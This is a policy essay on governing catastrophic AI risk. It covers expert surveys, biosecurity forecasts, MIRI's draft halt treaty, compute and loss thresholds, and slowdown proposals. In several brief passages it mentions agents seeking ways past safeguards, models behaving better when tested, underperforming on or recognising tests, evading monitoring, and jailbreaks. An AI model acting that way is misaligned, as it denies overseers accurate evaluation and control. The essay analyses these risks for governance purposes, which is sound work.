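A train travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 800 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 200. A speed limit can therefore make sure that the train stops in time, even though no law can shorten the stopping distance at a given speed. The equivalent for AI is to limit what an agent can reach before anybody needs to stop it, by restricting its permissions and isolating it in ways that do not depend on its cooperation.

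Perez recommends a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at several points, including the computing infrastructure it runs on, and emergency authority for officials to use that ability. He also recommends preparing for a stop that fails. Having several stopping points would not help if one agent could get past all of them. He observes that existing institutions are reasonably good at stopping a system once its harm is visible, but much weaker when a catastrophe unfolds too quickly to build a case. A catastrophe caused by a superintelligence would probably unfold that quickly.

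### What aviation can measure

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, two powers that American AI law lacks. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency knew which aircraft it was grounding and had clear authority over them, and Boeing had to satisfy it before they could fly again. Regulators had certified the design, so the case also shows that approval can fail badly.

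The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s. Not all of that decline is due to regulation, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved. But airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so investigators can compare accident rates before and after a change and learn from each crash.

AI offers no comparable record. If nobody has seen a catastrophe in *n* years, and each year carries the same independent risk, the highest annual risk still consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence is

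1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Five years without a catastrophe would be consistent with an annual risk as high as 45 per cent, and ten years with a risk as high as 26 per cent. A million flights without a crash would put the risk below about three in a million per flight. AI's record is even less informative than this suggests, because the models change every few months, while a certified aircraft remains nearly the same machine for decades. AI models, unlike aircraft, may also behave better when they are being tested.

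Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because severe accidents there are also too rare to count. American regulators therefore study lesser events that could have led to one. In simplified form,

annual risk = number of such events × average chance that one becomes a disaster.

With 20 events a year and a 1 in 2,000 chance for each, the annual risk would be about 1 per cent. A regulator can watch the number of events fall and estimate the chance for each event by working out which of the reactor's remaining safeguards would also have had to fail.

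AI regulators could count near misses too, but they would have trouble estimating how close each one came to something worse. Nobody knows this for the Hugging Face breach, and METR's agreement with OpenAI ruled out asking what the agents might have done in other circumstances. Engineers know how a reactor's valves and pumps fit together, but much of a frontier model's behaviour remains unexplained. Unlike a valve, an agent may also look for a way past the remaining safeguards.

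Even a simple count of near misses would require developers to report events in which nobody was hurt, and SB 53 doesn't cover most such events. New York's definitions are similar, but its new office can require additional reports by regulation, so it could start collecting near-miss reports in 2027 without a new law.

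## Expert estimates of how much mitigation helps

Researchers can ask experts how likely an AI catastrophe is with and without further safeguards, since they can't count AI catastrophes as they can air crashes. One way to do this is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

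### Risk with and without further measures

The study covers 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

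The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for the five risks with the clearest figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
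|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The relative reduction is the fall divided by the starting figure, so for dangerous capabilities it is (21.5 − 12) / 21.5, or about 44 per cent. The relative reductions are approximate because Saeri and colleagues round the mitigated figures to the nearest whole number.

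Supporters of partial measures can cite the last column, where the experts expected affordable steps to remove roughly two fifths of the danger or more, including almost half of the danger from misalignment. Business as usual already includes the safeguards that existed in 2025, so the reduction reflects only what further measures would add.

Advocates of a halt can cite the column before it. If a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years recurred in each later five-year period, the total risk would reach 40 per cent after 20 years. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent even with mitigation. Besides the three in the table, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10 per cent, a level that would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, according to Saeri and colleagues. The study therefore supports the claim that mitigation reduces risk but counts against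 the claim that it prevents catastrophe. The experts did not consider a halt, so the study doesn't show how one would compare.

Many of these catastrophes would be much smaller than those that worry MIRI. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some harms on their list already cost more than that every year. An expert who gave misalignment a 9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might have been thinking of a very expensive software failure, and the published figures do not separate such cases from mass death.

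### What the experts may have had in mind

Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague because they thought a precise description, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. As a result, one expert may have imagined better incident reporting and another a licensing system with heavy fines. A government can't learn from the study which measures would achieve the reduction, or how much interpretability would contribute.

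The line between the scenarios was also unclear. At the time of the survey, the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models applied but were not yet enforceable. An expert could reasonably have counted their later enforcement as an existing practice or as a new mitigation. The second scenario also assumes that companies and governments make the effort. Competition is a main reason they might not, although it shows the largest relative reduction in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that a race between developers could weaken company safeguards and government oversight together, which would be another common-cause failure.

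The largest percentage-point falls were mostly in the risks that started highest. Experts may think those dangers are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. But a high figure also has more room to fall. A risk of 21 per cent can drop by 10 points, which is more than the whole of an 8 per cent risk. Comparing relative reductions partly corrects for this, but Saeri and colleagues say their study design cannot separate the three explanations.

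The study reports averages, which a few very high estimates can raise substantially. If 18 of 20 experts put a risk at 2 per cent and the other two put it at 50 per cent, the average is 6.8 per cent. The experts in this study disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes are, so a minority with high estimates may account for much of the finding that every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more.

The 24 figures also cannot be combined into a total, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could make others more likely. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, would fit at least two categories. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. It would be 71 per cent if every risk stood at 5 per cent with mitigation and all the risks were independent.

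### An earlier survey of specific measures

An older survey has the opposite weakness, because it named its measures but did not ask how much each would lower the risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

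| Measure | Experts who agreed, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside limits that trigger an immediate halt when a model crosses them | 51–78% |

These percentages show how many experts think a measure reduces a risk, not how large a reduction they expect. If 87 per cent agree that audits reduce a risk, each of them might expect it to fall by a twentieth or by half. At least 91 per cent also considered each measure technically feasible, so by 2024 few of these experts saw technology as the main obstacle.

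Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Real measures have not always met those conditions. Incident reporting received the highest agreement of any measure, yet California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Only 8 per cent of the experts came from industry, where people might have known better how companies would comply.

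### Safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* in 2025. It questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated how likely people were, under specific measures, to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

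The median expert put this chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25 per cent without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them. The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly nine tenths.

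This result is much more encouraging than the Delphi study's, plausibly because a person who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain both instructions and genetic material, and companies can obstruct both. A misaligned superintelligence would offer no such obvious points of control, so the result is weak evidence about that danger.

The estimate of 0.4 per cent also depends on three conditions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Frontier models must have closed weights, they must have safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), and major economies must require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

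The first condition does not hold in late 2026, since Moonshot published the weights of one of the strongest Chinese models in November. That model trails the best closed ones and arguably falls outside the frontier. But it may well have caught up with OpenAI's o3, which had matched the virologists by April 2025, 19 months before Moonshot's release.

The second condition only partly holds. Anthropic's newer safeguards did well in testing, but the company has disclosed a gap in its classifiers, and safeguards on open models are easy to remove.

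Screening of DNA and RNA synthesis orders appears to be incomplete, at least in the United States. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends requiring screening for all orders of more than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, including orders from private companies. This suggests that the law does not already require it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls American biosecurity measures "ill-equipped" for the threat and identifies model safeguards and oversight of synthesis as two critical choke points.

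The low figure therefore describes what governments and companies could achieve but have not yet achieved. Screening looks especially valuable now that capable open models exist, because a supplier can refuse a suspicious order no matter which model helped the customer write it. Screening also fails for different reasons than a filter inside a chatbot does, as defence in depth requires.

### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

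The added danger may have been smaller than the experts believed. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus.

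In the group without AI, 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those with AI. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median prediction for the AI group was 27 per cent, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40 per cent, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16 per cent.

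After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. Such a result is possible because models have improved a great deal since 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI enabled people with little training to match or outperform experts at biology tasks done on a computer. But keeping cells alive for several weeks takes manual skill that written advice may not supply.

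Forecasts in the same field had therefore been wrong in both directions. Most participants in the earlier study expected AI to match the virologists on the written test only after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. Forecasters then greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. A safeguard's value depends on both capabilities, since it prevents little harm if the model would not have helped anyway.

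### Slow progress and slowdown policies

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

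| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The estimated risk by 2100 is 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress, but this does not necessarily mean that a policy of slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths.

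That does not follow, because the experts were predicting what would happen if progress turned out to be slow, for whatever reason. The most likely reason might be that advanced AI is hard to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is hard to build in half of possible worlds and easy in the rest. Progress is slow and the risk is 2 per cent in the hard worlds, while progress is rapid and the risk is 10 per cent in the easy ones. If a law held developers back until 2030 in an easy world, the technology would be no harder to build afterwards, and the risk there might fall only from 10 to 8 per cent, a quarter of the gap between the two forecasts.

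A slowdown policy could also do better than this. Forecasters who expected more danger from rapid progress argued that it leaves society and lawmakers less time to adapt, and a government could use a deliberate delay to help them do so. A policy might also have drawbacks that natural slowness lacks, such as giving an advantage to countries that ignore it. The panel's figures don't show how large these effects would be.

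Neither scenario resembles a halt in AI development. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the panel's slowest scenario for already involving something close to human-level AI by the end of 2030. The institute describes less advanced AI in that scenario, but in both descriptions developers keep building more capable models throughout the decade.

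The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US directive against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count as such a restriction under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models.

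### The case against relying on these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of this kind. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because physics relates asteroids' size to how often they strike and how much damage they do, but there is no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are only personal judgments expressed as numbers.

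Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on ordinary questions does not show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1 per cent. Call that lower limit ε. Under a standard scoring rule, their average scores differ by only about ε², or 0.0001. Over *N* forecasts, luck alone moves each average by about

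√(0.1 / *N*).

For the difference to be detectable, this has to be much smaller than ε², so *N* must be much larger than 0.1 / ε⁴, which is 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts. No realistic track record could therefore show whether an expert who gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe should have said 0.08 per cent.

They also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or to take up forecasting. Under the scoring rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens is also unlimited, so a high guess is safer than a low one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own study. Only 163 of the 826 experts they invited through two of their recruitment channels took part, and those may have been the more worried ones.

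This criticism weakens the estimates of absolute risk more than the comparisons between scenarios. An expert who overstates the risk threefold both with and without mitigation will still report the right relative reduction. But the reduction is also a guess, because nobody has observed a safeguard preventing an AI catastrophe. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that AI has no natural baseline without mitigation. Companies make their systems more controllable to sell them, so it is unclear which mitigations "business as usual" excludes.

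Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another commenter points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. It is even harder to be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, which the essay also claims. Incident reporting and DNA screening meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard fairly easily, since both would help against accidents and crimes unrelated to AI. Expensive measures are harder to justify without some idea of how large the risk is.

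### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to trust forecasts of AI's abilities, because these can soon be checked against what happens. Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

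Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had solved 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which its AI agents had found.

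Some groups made much more accurate forecasts over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly the actual result of 40.7. The same forecasters expected 62 per cent on Cybench, a hacking test, and AI scored 82. The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted an especially fast rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Forecasters therefore often underestimate AI, but not always. The laboratory trial also shows that a high test score can exaggerate how much a model helps in practice.

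These errors affect how much weight each of the panel's scenarios deserves. The experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If we consider only those two scenarios and give slow progress an 80 per cent chance, the overall risk is 3.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10). If we give rapid progress the 80 per cent chance instead, the same estimates produce an overall risk of 8.4 per cent.

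Misjudging how fast AI will advance can also make a good safeguard arrive too late. Most of the biosecurity experts thought AI would reach the virology threshold after 2030. If a government had trusted them and scheduled mandatory DNA screening for 2030, the screening would have started about five years after AI reached the threshold.

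## Halts and slowdowns held to the same tests

None of these forecasters estimated what a halt would achieve, and no government has stopped frontier development. The case for a halt therefore depends on the details of proposed plans, the record of comparable treaties, and a few short slowdowns that companies have tried.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would try to bring in every other country. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

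| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Unrestricted up to 10²² operations, allowed with approval and monitoring up to 10²⁴, prohibited above that |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ operations |
| Owning AI chips outside monitored sites | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Research | Prohibited if it advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify |

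An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At half that speed, they would need about 15 days for 10²² operations, five months for 10²³, four years for 10²⁴ and 400 years for 10²⁶. The chip limit would make it very hard to train a large new model in secret. It would do less to stop someone from improving an existing model, because a cluster of the permitted size could pass the 10²³ limit in five months. Moonshot and other developers have published the weights of strong models that a secret project could start from.

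The coalition would check compliance in several ways:

1. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Officials would track new chips from the small number of factories that make them.
3. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.
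4. Governments would interview AI researchers and gather intelligence on their work.
5. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done prohibited research.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the prohibited research, few enough for governments to track. But AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, and the agreement would let people keep running them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that models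 may be close to this point.

The coalition would first respond to open violations with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, its members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. Barnett and Scher rated the danger of war under a halt as low, but that rating assumes countries would rarely need to go so far. The governing council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would approve surprise inspections and would need consensus for any new step. If that rule covers inspections, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft explicitly protects.

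Scher and colleagues model parts of their text on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty may still have limited the number of nuclear states, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that such precedents show that governments can set up an agreement like theirs, but not that it would work.

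Small risks also accumulate during a halt. If a secret project had a 0.5 per cent chance of success each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 14 per cent. That is much lower than the 45 per cent risk from continued development at 2 per cent a year. But a 30-year halt would meet Nanda's rough standard of 99.9 per cent reliability only if its annual failure rate were no more than about 0.003 per cent, and no one could demonstrate in advance that a treaty would achieve that.

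In Scher and colleagues' account, a short halt is more like a strong partial measure than a solution. They write that a pause of about five years could be much safer than the current race but "might not be enough", and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

### What a limit on computation would catch

Compute limits work best when dangerous models need far more computation than harmless ones, but there is reason to doubt that they do. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that these figures include reinforcement learning and calls them "really bad news" for most proposed agreements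 that rely on monitoring computation.

In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the strongest Claude models may have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic's newer methods could produce an equally capable model with a third as many. The table shows which models each of three fixed limits would catch.

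| Computation used in training | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁵ | MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 5 × 10²⁵ (hypothetical) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, approximately) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 5 × 10²³ (hypothetical) | Missed | Missed | Allowed with monitoring |

A training limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so Kaplan's disclosure does not make it ineffective, but the margin is smaller than outsiders had assumed.

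Better algorithms shrink that margin every year. If a certain level of ability takes *C* operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it drops below a limit *L* after

*t* = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues assume *g* is 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about 6, and the highest estimate Barnett cites is 60. The bottom row shows the case where a ban on research slows progress to a factor of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration.

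| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a 10²⁶ model fits under MIRI's limit | Time until a 10²⁵ model does |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 5.7 years |

Even at the slowest of the three published rates of progress, threefold a year, a limit on computation alone would fail within five years. By then, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 4 × 10²³. The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but after five years it would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one H100, roughly the power of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and do not want them to try.

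Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like that could use up almost two years of the margin at once, perhaps without warning. A long halt would therefore depend mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion, noting that any computing power that escapes the restrictions can do more as algorithms improve.

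### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals with support inside the industry would slow development instead of stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not specify when to use them. Like MIRI's off switch, these tools would give governments an option before they agree on whether to use it.

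Dario Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace development. The government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

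OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal at the end of the month. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

A bill submitted to California's legislature on 8 December would turn some of these ideas into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The table shows what would activate each proposal.

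| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None specified | Governments gain tools to slow development |
| Amodei's speed limit | A developer finishes training a much stronger model | The model cannot help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's power to block training | The government judges a training run too risky | The run does not go ahead |
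| SB 27's research cap | A developer has spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year and trained a model above 10²⁵ operations | Research may use only a set share of its computing power |
| OpenAI's limits | AI reaches an agreed level of ability | Developers go no further until they show adequate safeguards |
| MIRI's agreement | A training run would exceed 10²⁴ operations | The run is illegal |

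Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. It will not use a new frontier model for AI capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The shortest wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry is more than four times as long. This difference is some evidence that competition limits what companies will do voluntarily, since a company that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals, while a law would make them wait too.

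The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one generation of AI leads to the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year cycle by about 25 per cent, but it would make a 30-day cycle four times as long. A 14-day wait would lengthen the same cycles by about 4 and 47 per cent respectively. These are upper limits, because developers could continue their research with older models during the wait. A wait would therefore do little to slow current development, but it could slow development a great deal if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

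In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), who supports a halt, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he argues that the car needs to stop.

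Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 would shorten it by about 69 per cent, while slowing to 85 would shorten it by only about 11 per cent. A shorter braking distance helps only if the driver can see the edge in time. Similarly, slowing AI development is much more useful if tests can show that danger is near, and Häggström assumes they cannot. His comparison also leaves out what developers could do with the extra time, such as improving the tests.

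A delay at Anthropic produced some safety work that had not been done at the previous pace. The company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and says it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic has not shown how serious these issues were, and none of the repairs addresses the problem of giving AI the intended goals.

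Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, think the bill could provide an extra year if things went very well. Their biggest worry is that both of its limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold could probably outperform the older, larger models that companies would otherwise have to use during the wait. Companies could then continue their research with the smaller model. Lifland and colleagues want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption. They also warn that independent checks on how companies use their computing power would not begin until 18 months after the cap takes effect.

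### Choosing a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal needs a way to measure how capable AI has become. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggests combining pre-training loss with other measures. Pre-training loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better.

Loss has one clear advantage over a count of operations because it improves when developers find better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it "directionally much better than just compute". OpenAI revealed commercially sensitive information by publishing its figures, which gives the proposal some credibility.

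Kaplan welcomes shared measures but has three objections to relying on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its later model o1 scores 142.5, although their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

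His second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic has said that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026). It is also concerned that companies held back by such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

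Different companies' losses are not directly comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common limit on loss would need a shared set of texts that all companies keep out of their training data.

Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to measure. The table compares the options.

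| Measure | Does it reflect better algorithms? | Does it reflect gains from reinforcement learning? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | No | It counts the operations but not the gain in ability | Developers can achieve more with less |
| Pre-training loss | Yes, in pre-training | No | Developers can make the figure look worse on purpose |
| Tested ability | Yes | Yes | A model may underperform or recognise the test |
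| Ability to evade monitoring | Partly | Partly | Testers may not know every way to evade it |
| Speed of AI research | Yes | Yes | Experts disagree about the figure |

METR's work at Anthropic has shown how hard it is to tell whether a company has passed a threshold for the speed of research. A limit based on several measures would be harder to cheat than one based on loss alone if any one of them could trigger it. If triggering the limit took all of them, the developer could avoid it by cheating on just one.

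Somebody also has to check models that companies have not released. Kaplan's charts include three of these, and the latest, from November 2026, is considerably more capable than any model Anthropic has released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders could not have measured it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators access to internal data, including how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Any limit on internal models would need similar access at every company it covers.

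### A national ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

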